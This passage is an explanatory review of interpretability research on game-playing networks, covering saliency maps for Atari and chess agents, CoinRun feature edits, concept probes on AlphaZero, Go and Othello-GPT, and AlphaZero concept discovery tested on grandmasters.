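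The paper describes the last method as marginally better than no map, which contradicts these figures. If the figures are right, a poor map is much worse than none. The gain from SARFA is substantial, but its maps acted as hints. They explained moves by Stockfish, a far stronger player than any of the participants, so they pointed to the pieces that mattered in the solution. Three experts rated above 2200 also marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps agreed best with their choices. Both results show that the maps match good human chess analysis, but a map could do that without matching how Stockfish computed its move.

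SARFA scores pieces by removing them, so it can't score a king or an empty square. It removes one piece at a time, so it has the same problem with the two rooks that guard the same square. Shapley values avoid this problem but take a lot of computation, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies ways to estimate them with less.

### Claims that a test can refute

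In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps. Only three had further experimental evidence. Some of the 46 were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues proposed writing each claim in a fixed form that names the salient object, what the agent has therefore learned to represent, and the behaviour that results. They tested three such claims with Toybox, a version of Atari games that lets a researcher change the state of the game as well as its pixels. They trained one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man.

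- **Tunnels in Breakout.** Strong agents often knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. The tunnel is salient, so people had inferred that agents aim at it. Atrey and colleagues moved the whole wall sideways, tunnel included. The tunnel's saliency faded when it moved left and grew when it moved right, so it depended heavily on the location.
- **The score in Amidar.** The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Each change affected the agent's reward, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score followed almost the same course as before. Changes in reward and changes in saliency correlated only weakly, at 0.04 to 0.27.
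- **Enemies in Amidar.** Enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached, as if the agent were watching for collisions. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and saliency were weak and differed in sign from enemy to enemy. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies themselves, there was practically no effect.

In the tunnel and enemy experiments, Atrey and colleagues measured only saliency, so the agents may still have aimed at tunnels or avoided enemies in ways the maps missed. The score experiment is more informative because they measured both saliency and play. The map correctly showed that the score affected the agent's play, but it gave almost no indication of how the agent would respond to a change in the score. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and experiments on the game to test them.

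### Maps that ignore the network

Some saliency maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. Maps made from plain gradients, which measure the effect of tiny changes to each pixel, changed as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, barely changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no training. Such a map might well convince a viewer, who would expect a classifier to recognize a bird by its outline.

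This test can be too harsh. If a picture contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both react mainly to that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these pictures.

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested whether saliency maps for agents playing four Atari games change when the agents' weights are randomized. The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues did poorly. Its maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer has the most direct influence on the action. This happened because the method's formula counts all actions. When Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action, the maps depended far more on the weights.

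In a second test, Huber and colleagues obscured the whole screen and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the most salient. If a map is faithful, this should quickly restore the agent's original output. When the cover was black, SARFA generally did best at restoring the preference for the chosen action. The simplest method, which makes its map by covering the screen one square at a time, did better at restoring the overall value in most games. When the cover was random noise, uncovering pixels in a random order restored the agent's preference slightly better than any of the maps in two of the four games. Making the maps with a different kind of cover improved the results, but those maps did little better than chance on the black screen. A saliency map therefore reflects how the agent reacts to one way of obscuring the picture.

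### CoinRun and the blinded agent

A stricter check is to use a map to predict the effect of changing the network itself. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) did this with an agent for CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past circular saws, moving enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. The game generates each level at random, so the agent can't memorise a route. The agent sees one 64 × 64 image at a time and has no memory. It is rewarded only for collecting the coin, so its value estimate is roughly the probability of completing the level, with a small discount for delay.

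Hilton and colleagues started from the activations a of a middle layer instead of the pixels. If F is the rest of the network, from that layer to the value estimate, they gave each activation the credit

a · ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

which means raising all the activations together from zero to their actual size and adding up what each one contributes along the way. The credits add up to F(a) − F(0), so they account for the whole difference from a blank layer. A second step grouped the layer's 32 channels into a few features, and example images showed that these responded to saws, coins, enemies moving left, and so on.

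The agent failed about one level in 200, and the features usually helped to explain why. In one case an enemy passed in front of a saw, and the agent, which could not remember the saw, jumped towards it. Hilton and colleagues also found brief errors in the value estimate. The estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one frame when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature, and fell from 94% to 85% when the agent's own crouching figure activated the saw feature.

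They then edited the weights of the next layer so that it ignored one feature, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels failed, by cause:

| | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
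| Original agent, saws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

This is good evidence that the features do what their labels suggest, because the edits caused the predicted kind of failure and almost no other. Enemies can turn round, which may explain the rise from 0.12 to 0.97. The agent also doesn't use its value estimate to play, so the edits show that the policy relies on features that Hilton and colleagues had found through that estimate. The last row shows that an agent that could not see saws at all would fail far more often than the edited one, so the edits must have missed other ways the network detects saws.

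Credits are hard to interpret when two objects always appear together, because the network can divide the credit between them in different ways. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view, where there is always both a coin and a long wall. The network could reach that total by adding 1 point for each, or by adding 3 for the coin and subtracting 1 for the wall. A positive credit for the coin also doesn't prove that the agent is trying to reach it. A similar agent, trained with the coin always at the end of the level, ran past the coin when researchers put it elsewhere.

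The method also depended on varied training. Two researchers rated between 4% and 53% of the features as interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, and between 70% and 96% in agents trained on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues suggest that a network forms understandable features only when it is trained on enough variety. They call this highly unproven, partly because the raters could sometimes guess which kind of agent they were rating.

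### What people learn from maps and reward bars

Hilton and colleagues were specialists using a purpose-built interface, whereas *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) studied 124 people with no training in AI. On each turn of a simple strategy game, an agent had to attack an object in one of four quadrants. One group of participants saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the agent's value estimate split by type of reward, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received.

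At the end, everyone described how the agent worked. People who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005), but seeing only one kind did not lead to a significant improvement. No group's predictions improved over the session. At three decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with none predicted best, apparently because a simple rule such as "attack the enemy with the lowest health" worked there. Some people with both explanations tried to use everything they had seen, and they ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

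The bars helped some people find a real fault. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent predicted penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked its own side at random to explore, and its estimates still included the penalties for those attacks after the exploration had stopped.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

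Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) designed the method in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* to take account of the earlier criticisms. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in an object, such as the paddle in Pong, and average the total over 50 frames. Because they use the same frames throughout training, any change in an object's share of the saliency must come from the agent's weights, not the object's size or colour. They also compare agents trained in different ways, repeat the main results with other saliency methods, and look for matching differences in behaviour, for example by recolouring the bricks in Breakout. They found agents that pursued unintended strategies because of how the reward was set up, and a simulated human body that relied too much on a redundant sense. Beylier and colleagues include the behavioural tests because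 they accept that saliency alone can't establish what the policy uses. Agreement between saliency methods is weaker support, since the methods may share a flaw.

None of these studies could compare a map with a complete account of how the agent works, because nobody has one. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) address this by rebuilding the Atari console, a complex machine whose every step is known. Their two versions reproduce the original emulator's memory and screen exactly on all 64 games they support. They also provide gradients, so a researcher can use a saliency method to identify which byte of the program or which joystick input produced a pixel, then check the result against the known mechanism. The gradients come from a smoothed version of the console's yes-or-no logic, so an error might be due to the smoothing rather than the saliency method. Maier and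 colleagues have so far demonstrated the idea on the path from joystick to screen. They have not yet used it to test explanations of a trained agent, where the workings of the network would still be unknown even though those of the console are known.

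## Finding human concepts inside the network

A saliency map can show that a decision depends on a knight, but not whether the network represents the knight as a defender, a target or part of a fork. Probes can test this more directly. McGrath and colleagues trained probes for many chess concepts on AlphaZero's activations to find out which concepts they contain, in which blocks, and from what point in training.

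### A probe for every block and checkpoint

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that gives each position a number. Some concepts are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the side to move can capture the opponent's queen. Others are scores, such as mobility. The team took many of the scores from Stockfish 8's evaluation function and wrote another 116 concepts themselves, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure.

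The positions came from 100,000 human games. For each scored concept, they ran AlphaZero on 100,000 of these positions, recorded one block's activations z, and chose the weights w and the constant b that made this quantity as small as possible (leaving aside a similar penalty on b):

average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ Σ|wᵢ|

The first term is the probe's error. The second penalises every weight that isn't zero, so most weights end up at zero and the probe is *sparse*. Without the penalty, a probe with 16,384 input activations could easily fit chance patterns in the training positions.

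They scored each probe on 30,000 other positions:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the concept's average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. If a concept has the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 in four positions and the probe has an error of 0.5 in each, r² is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

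McGrath and colleagues repeated this for all 20 blocks and for many checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training). In the journal version, they also treat the untrained network as a control, alongside the raw input and random targets. Even random weights spread the input over many more numbers, which can make a concept easier to fit. The random targets scored zero everywhere. Since the positions never changed, any rise in a score during training had to come from changes in the network.

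### What AlphaZero's blocks contain

Early in AlphaZero's training, the probes predicted Stockfish's total score poorly. They began to improve after 16,000 training steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, probes placed after the network's tenth block had an r² above 0.75. This result is not very surprising, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game or a Stockfish evaluation, because any two good forecasts of who is winning will largely agree.

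The narrower concepts are better evidence. Probes for whether the side to move was in check, or could capture a queen, did poorly on the raw input and improved over the early blocks. This gradual rise makes sense because each filter in a block combines only neighbouring squares, so the network needs several blocks to work out a bishop's attack across the board. Most scores stopped rising after about block 10. Many concepts became readable at around 32,000 training steps.

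Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the method with eight concepts on networks from a second training run, Leela Chess Zero, that share AlphaZero's architecture. The results were very similar to AlphaZero's. Check became readable first, followed by threats to either queen.

In well-trained networks, the scores for threats and imbalance peaked in an early block and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information and then discards it, or recodes it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. As with king safety, the result depends on Stockfish's formula, and AlphaZero may weigh threats differently.

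A few concepts never scored well, and most of these concerned pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The low scores don't show that AlphaZero ignores these concepts. There are usually more pawns than other pieces, so a probe may need weights for many squares to count them, and the sparsity penalty discourages using many weights.

### Queens about to be captured

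McGrath and colleagues also examined the worst 0.05% of errors, about 15 positions, from a good probe for Stockfish's total score at block 10 of the final network. In 12 of these positions, the probe rated the position better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

The likely reason is that the two engines search differently. Stockfish searches further ahead when an exchange of pieces is under way, so its evaluation function can still count a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange and use the network's estimate, so that estimate has to account for the capture. The probe was trained to reproduce Stockfish's number from activations that apparently already reflected the loss of the queen.

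This was the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint they examined, so they didn't choose it for its neat result. Their explanation is still an after-the-fact interpretation of a dozen positions. A direct test would compare the probe's predictions with Stockfish's scores once the queen is off the board.

### Confounders, and the words of Go commentators

A probe can succeed by detecting a confounder, a feature correlated with the concept, instead of the concept itself. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows this using representations that lack the concept but contain a correlated feature. The probes still beat chance, and they did better when the correlation was stronger. Testing on new positions doesn't reveal the problem if the same correlation holds there.

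Confounders are a particular worry when the concepts come from human language. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) uses 9,524 full-size Go games with 458,182 comments by volunteer reviewers. Probes were trained to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position used a given Go term. The paper probes two networks, one trained to imitate human moves and ELF OpenGo, which was trained by reinforcement learning, like AlphaGo Zero. Given a random position whose comment uses the term and another whose comment doesn't, the scores below give the chance that a probe ranks the first higher, so guessing gets 0.5.

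| Term | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki (standard local sequence) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko (repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari (threat to capture) | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Up (towards the centre) | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Go terms were clearly easier to predict than 60 ordinary words used as controls, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. But one control word, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, better than most of the Go terms. Tomlin and colleagues attribute this to its correlation with certain Go concepts. The scores for Go terms could also reflect correlations with other features. Pincers and joseki mostly belong to the opening, for example, so a probe could predict them fairly well just from how empty the board is.

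The Go terms were generally easiest to predict from later layers, which counts against so simple an explanation, because a probe can count stones on the raw board. Patterns that a program can detect by rule, such as walls and eyes, were easiest to predict from early layers, with average scores of 0.96 and 0.98. The averages for the commentary terms were only 0.68 and 0.70, partly because reviewers often don't mention what is obvious. These results don't show how either network uses the concepts, and Tomlin and colleagues don't claim that they do.

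### How strong a probe, and which concept

A more flexible probe can find more, but it may also compute the concept itself instead of finding it in the network. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) credits this objection to Hewitt and Liang (2019). An experiment with Othello shows how a control can answer it. In Othello, players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs enclosed in a line between two of their own.

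In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, to predict legal moves rather than to win. The model received only lists of moves, with no board and no rules, yet its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

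To test whether the model represented the board internally, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares in every layer, not much better than on an untrained model. Probes with one extra layer misclassified as few as 1.7%. These stronger probes still misclassified about a quarter of the squares on the untrained model, so their extra capacity alone cannot explain the low error rate.

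The linear probes had failed because they used the labels "black" and "white". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for black and white. Converting "mine" to "black" requires combining the disc's status with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do.

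Some of the missing pawn concepts in AlphaZero might likewise be present under a different description. A probe can only test for concepts that a researcher has thought of, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, concludes that it is mainly useful to people who already expect certain properties to matter. In a newer approach, researchers split the activations into recurring features and then examine what each one responds to. *Chessformer* (2026) applies this approach to the chess network Maia-3 and reports many features that match forks and pins and activate most strongly on the squares involved. People still have to name the features, so patterns they don't recognise may go unlabelled.

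### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

If Othello-GPT uses its internal board to choose moves, changing that board should change the moves. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions:

1. Run the model on a partial game and choose one square to change, for example from white to black.
2. Partway through the computation, adjust the activations until the probe reads the new colour.
3. Let the model continue, making the same adjustment in each later layer so that older information doesn't undo the change.
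4. If the edited board has N legal moves, take the model's top N predictions and count the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

The edit cut the average number of errors in the predictions, scored against the new board, from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that could never arise in legal play, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model was not just reproducing a similar game from its training data. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by simply adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, cutting errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

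The edits show that the internal board affects the predictions, but it isn't the model's only way to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when more of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board still worked in these late positions, with 0.112 errors on average. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which examines how models adapt to new tasks, argues that the Othello model relies on heuristics rather than the full state of the board. The editing results are compatible with the model using both.

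The edit is needed because a model can contain a board representation without using it to choose moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a single-layer version chose legal moves about 95% of the time and contained a linear board representation much like the one in the first layer of larger models. Editing that representation showed that the model did not use it. In a four-layer version, the edits worked as well as in the original.

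### Using a concept to win

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero-type agent for Hex, which, unlike Othello-GPT, was trained to win. In Hex, two players fill hexagonal cells, each trying to connect their own two sides of the board. The study compared what probes found in the agent's network with how the agent played, using nine concepts. One was the bridge, a pair of a player's pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the player can connect the pieces by taking the other.

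For each concept, the researchers built 2,500 boards with and without the pattern. As a control, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps the information but destroys the geometry of the game. They scored each probe by how much better it did on the original boards than on the scrambled ones. They also built 100 test boards per concept. In the tests for the bridge concept, the opponent intrudes on the bridge, and the agent loses unless it plays the bridge's other cell.

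By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win. But in about 25% of the tests it still wasted moves on dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. The probes for dead cells were also weaker. This may be a gap in the agent's knowledge, or the agent may waste these moves because avoiding them gains it nothing in a game it has already won.

Across 21 checkpoints, the agent's play generally began to improve before the probes did, and its search passed the tests before its policy network alone could. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search discovers the patterns and the network learns them by copying the search. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether the agent misplays the particular boards on which it fails to register a pattern. They also acknowledge that an agent with a general habit of interrupting nearly finished chains might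 pass many of the tests without distinguishing the patterns.

### Concepts present at every skill level

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found a related gap in Maia-2, a chess network that predicts the move a human of a given rating would play. They chose over a million positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones.

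Probes for 172 concepts were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating. But Maia-2 chose the best move in 14.4% of test positions for ratings below 1200, compared with 89.4% for ratings from 1800 to 1999. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the output layer, separately for each of 71 concepts, which raised the figure for the lowest ratings to 82.8%. When they trained the new layer only on activations from the highest rating, it still reached 80.0% at the lowest, so the useful information must be stored in much the same form at both.

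The steady probe scores are less surprising than the recovered moves, because all 172 concepts depend only on the current position, which Maia-2 receives in full at every rating. The new output layers also learned from the correct moves, so they show what can be decoded from the activations but not how the original network arrives at a blunder. Still, someone who looked only at the probe scores would have expected Maia-2 to play about equally well at every rating.

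### Chess with shuffled starting positions

The studies so far mostly tested probes on the kind of position they had learned from. A 2025 experiment by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, so that memorised openings are useless. The network was a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. The table shows the accuracy of the best of three kinds of probe after training on standard positions:

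| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues give the drop as 10–20% in their abstract, but the accuracies they report fall by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and does not really understand the concepts. The drop could equally have occurred because the probes had learned confounders from standard positions, such as typical squares for a knight. Probes trained only on Chess960 did no better overall, but they had very few training examples.

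Accuracy also fell with depth, from 70–85% in layers 2–5 to 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as increasingly "alien". Information about threats also fades in AlphaZero's deeper layers, which suggests a more ordinary possibility, that layers close to the output retain only the information needed to choose a move.

The network's rating is about 2750 in standard chess, but Lomasov and colleagues put its strength in Chess960 closer to that of an amateur. The probes kept most of their accuracy when the starting position changed, so their accuracy gave little indication of how badly the network would play.

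## Extracting concepts people do not have, and teaching them

A probe needs a concept that somebody has already defined, so it can't find chess knowledge that people lack. McGrath and colleagues also split AlphaZero's activations into recurring factors without labels, but the factors they could interpret were familiar chess ideas. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, then tested whether grandmasters could learn them.

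They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and represent it as a vector v in the activation space of one layer. If z is the layer's activations for a position, a larger v·z means the position contains more of the concept. Like a linear probe, this method misses anything the network stores in a more complicated form.

### From a search tree to a vector

People cannot label examples of a concept they do not have, so Schut and colleagues take examples from AlphaZero's search, which contains the line it chose and lines it rejected. They assume AlphaZero preferred the chosen line because of some concept its network represents.

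They started with 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself and kept 3,974 positions where its policy preferred a different move from that of an earlier version, 75 Elo points weaker. This favours knowledge that AlphaZero acquired late in training. For each position they compared the chosen line with a rejected one that had a clearly lower value, clearly fewer visits, or both. They then looked for the vector that solves this problem:

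minimise Σ|vᵢ|, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every depth t

Here z⁺ₜ holds the activations t half-moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ those at the same depth in the rejected line. Minimising the sum of the weights' sizes keeps v sparse, like the probes for known concepts. An invented layer with three activations shows how this works:

| Depth | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
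| 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 2, 1, −1 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1.5, 0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.5 |

Only the first activation is higher in the chosen line at both depths, so v = (1, 0, 0) meets both conditions with a single nonzero weight. A vector of zeros also meets them, so the calculation needs a minimum gap, which the published formula leaves out. With a minimum gap of 1, the solution is (1, 0, 0).

The method reverses the inequality when AlphaZero chooses a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece. It can also use only every second position, for concepts that matter to just one player.

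The real layers have up to 16,384 activations, while one position supplies at most a few dozen conditions, so many unrelated vectors could meet them by chance. Schut and colleagues reduced this problem by adding rejected lines that branch off later in the chosen line, but still expected many of the vectors to be useless or to apply to only one position.

They checked the optimisation on concepts with known labels. In AlphaZero's last shared block, the conditions held on new examples 99% of the time for the presence of a piece, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. A random vector would satisfy them about 50% of the time.

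### Filtering for teachable and new

To test whether a vector was teachable, Schut and colleagues collected other positions, which they call prototypes, in which the vector favoured AlphaZero's chosen line over a rejected one. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final network's preferred move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to imitate the final network's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

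As a control, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved much less than the students trained on prototypes, which suggests that training on prototypes is useful. But the prototype students also did better on random test positions, so the prototypes may have been better training material for chess in general, not just for one concept.

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from each set through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions among the activations. The last shared block had 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, although the human positions varied slightly more as raw input. They then rebuilt each concept vector from the main directions in each set. A vector passed if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error no matter how many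 directions were used. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 original vectors passed both filters.

I would be a mistake to read the novelty score as a measure of what people know.

Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, and the score depends on which positions occur in games. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears in games because opponents prevent it.

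### Amplifying a concept

To test whether a concept vector affects AlphaZero's moves, Schut and colleagues used a form of steering. They changed the activations to

z′ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how far to move towards the concept and β scales the added vector. They used puzzles from the Strategic Test Suite, which has 100 positions for each theme, such as knight outposts, and lists the good moves for each position. Amplifying a theme's vector could make the policy choose these moves more often, and the vectors that had done best in the earlier check on new examples gave the largest gains.

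This is evidence that the method can find directions that affect play, but all these themes were human ones. The preprint doesn't report the same test for the newly discovered concepts, so the evidence that AlphaZero relies on those is weaker. With the chosen β of 0.01 and an α of 0.5, the formula also halves the original activations and adds a vector only a hundredth as long as what remains, so some of the change in play could come from the shrinking. The smaller gains from poorer vectors count against this, but a run that only shrank the activations would have settled it.

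### Four grandmasters

The preprint names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They worked at home, in three stages:

1. In two hours, each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, without being told what the concepts were.
2. In one hour, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main line and some alternatives.
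3. In another two hours, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but only about 24 to 32 different positions, because the second stage repeated earlier puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave the wrong reasons for it.

The preprint reports only percentages. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version, give the counts:

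| Grandmaster | First stage | Third stage | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 11 |

The fourth player gained one puzzle in both versions of the paper. The preprint lists 44% in the last stage, which is 7 of 16. The journal version changed the count to 7 of 15 but still lists the improvement as 6%.

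The journal version also breaks the results down by concept. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles, with a stated standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small, because any set of whole-puzzle changes that fits these counts and this average gives at least 0.32. The average gain could still be as much as 2.7 standard errors above zero, so chance alone is not a very good explanation, though concepts tested on the same player are not independent.

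The bigger problem is that the study had no control group. Randomly splitting the puzzles between the first and third stages guards against a systematic difference in difficulty, but it can't show what caused the improvement. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a player might have learned to look for stranger moves. The journal version adds a discussion of this possibility, but argues that top players already search for such moves, and calls the study a "proof of concept". A second group could have studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions, as the control students did. If that group had improved as much, the players would have learned something about AlphaZero's style rather than the selected concepts.

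Counting only AlphaZero's move as correct is also a problem. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero as Black forced the draw at once. The grandmaster objected that this was in practice the worst of many drawing moves, because the others gave White chances to make a mistake. Schut and colleagues had deliberately kept positions with several moves of similar value, since removing them would have left mostly tactical puzzles. Giving credit for any equally good move would have been fairer. In the last stage, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another, so the scores may also miss some of what they learned.

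### One concept learned, another not

One grandmaster's score rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on a concept about restricting the opponent. In an early puzzle, the grandmaster brought White's bishop into play on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first plays the bishop further forward to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, then retreats to e3.

The pawn's move has left a weakness near where Black's king will shelter, and pawns can't move back, so the detour isn't the waste of time it appears to be. In one variation, White then gives up the queen for just a knight and a bishop but is still better because Black's king is exposed. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The sacrifice doesn't occur in AlphaZero's main line, where Black exchanges knights first. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

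In one of the puzzles the grandmaster later solved, a white bishop attacks a pawn, forcing a black rook to defend it, and White then starts an attack on the other side of the board. In the other, a black bishop moves to a better square and discourages White from advancing a pawn.

The idea these puzzles share is hard to identify. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving one's own pieces while limiting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses, which covers a lot of good chess. In the journal version, they acknowledge that the common idea may not be immediately clear. To help interpret the concept, they built a graph of which concepts predict one another, where this one is linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But the graph contains 29% of all possible links, so any single link is fairly weak evidence of what the concept means.

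The preprint's example of failure is about playing for space and active pieces while a pawn behind. In the first stage, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn advance but missed a quiet queen move that was part of the plan. In the third, AlphaZero again ignored the missing pawn and advanced a different pawn at the edge of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could bring a rook to c5 and keep the extra material. AlphaZero, by contrast, evaluated the rook as badly placed there and kept pushing its pawn to weaken Black's pawns.

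### Dictionaries of features

Schut and colleagues solve a separate problem for every vector. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a whole dictionary of features at once. It turns a layer's activations h into a list of feature strengths f, then tries to rebuild h from them:

f = ReLU(Wh + b),  ĥ = Df + b′

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣfᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features at zero, so only a few describe each position. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the positions that activate it most.

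Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, adapted this to plans in Leela Chess Zero. Each input joins the activations for the current position to those for a later position, taken from either the best line or a worse one. The dictionary has common features c, which should be the same for both lines, and differentiating features d, which should not be active in both. Training therefore adds the penalty

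Σ|c⁺ − c⁻| + Σ|d⁺d⁻|

where + marks the better line and − the worse.

Poupart shows features that seem to respond to the safety of pieces and to threats by rooks, but selected these examples by hand. The main check was whether a linear probe could use the features to tell better lines from worse ones. The probe scored 0.566 with the differentiating features and 0.537 with the common ones, which were supposed to carry no such information. Guessing scores about 0.5, so the features barely identify the better plan, and the two kinds are only weakly separated. Some common features had also become specific to particular lines, like entries in a look-up table.

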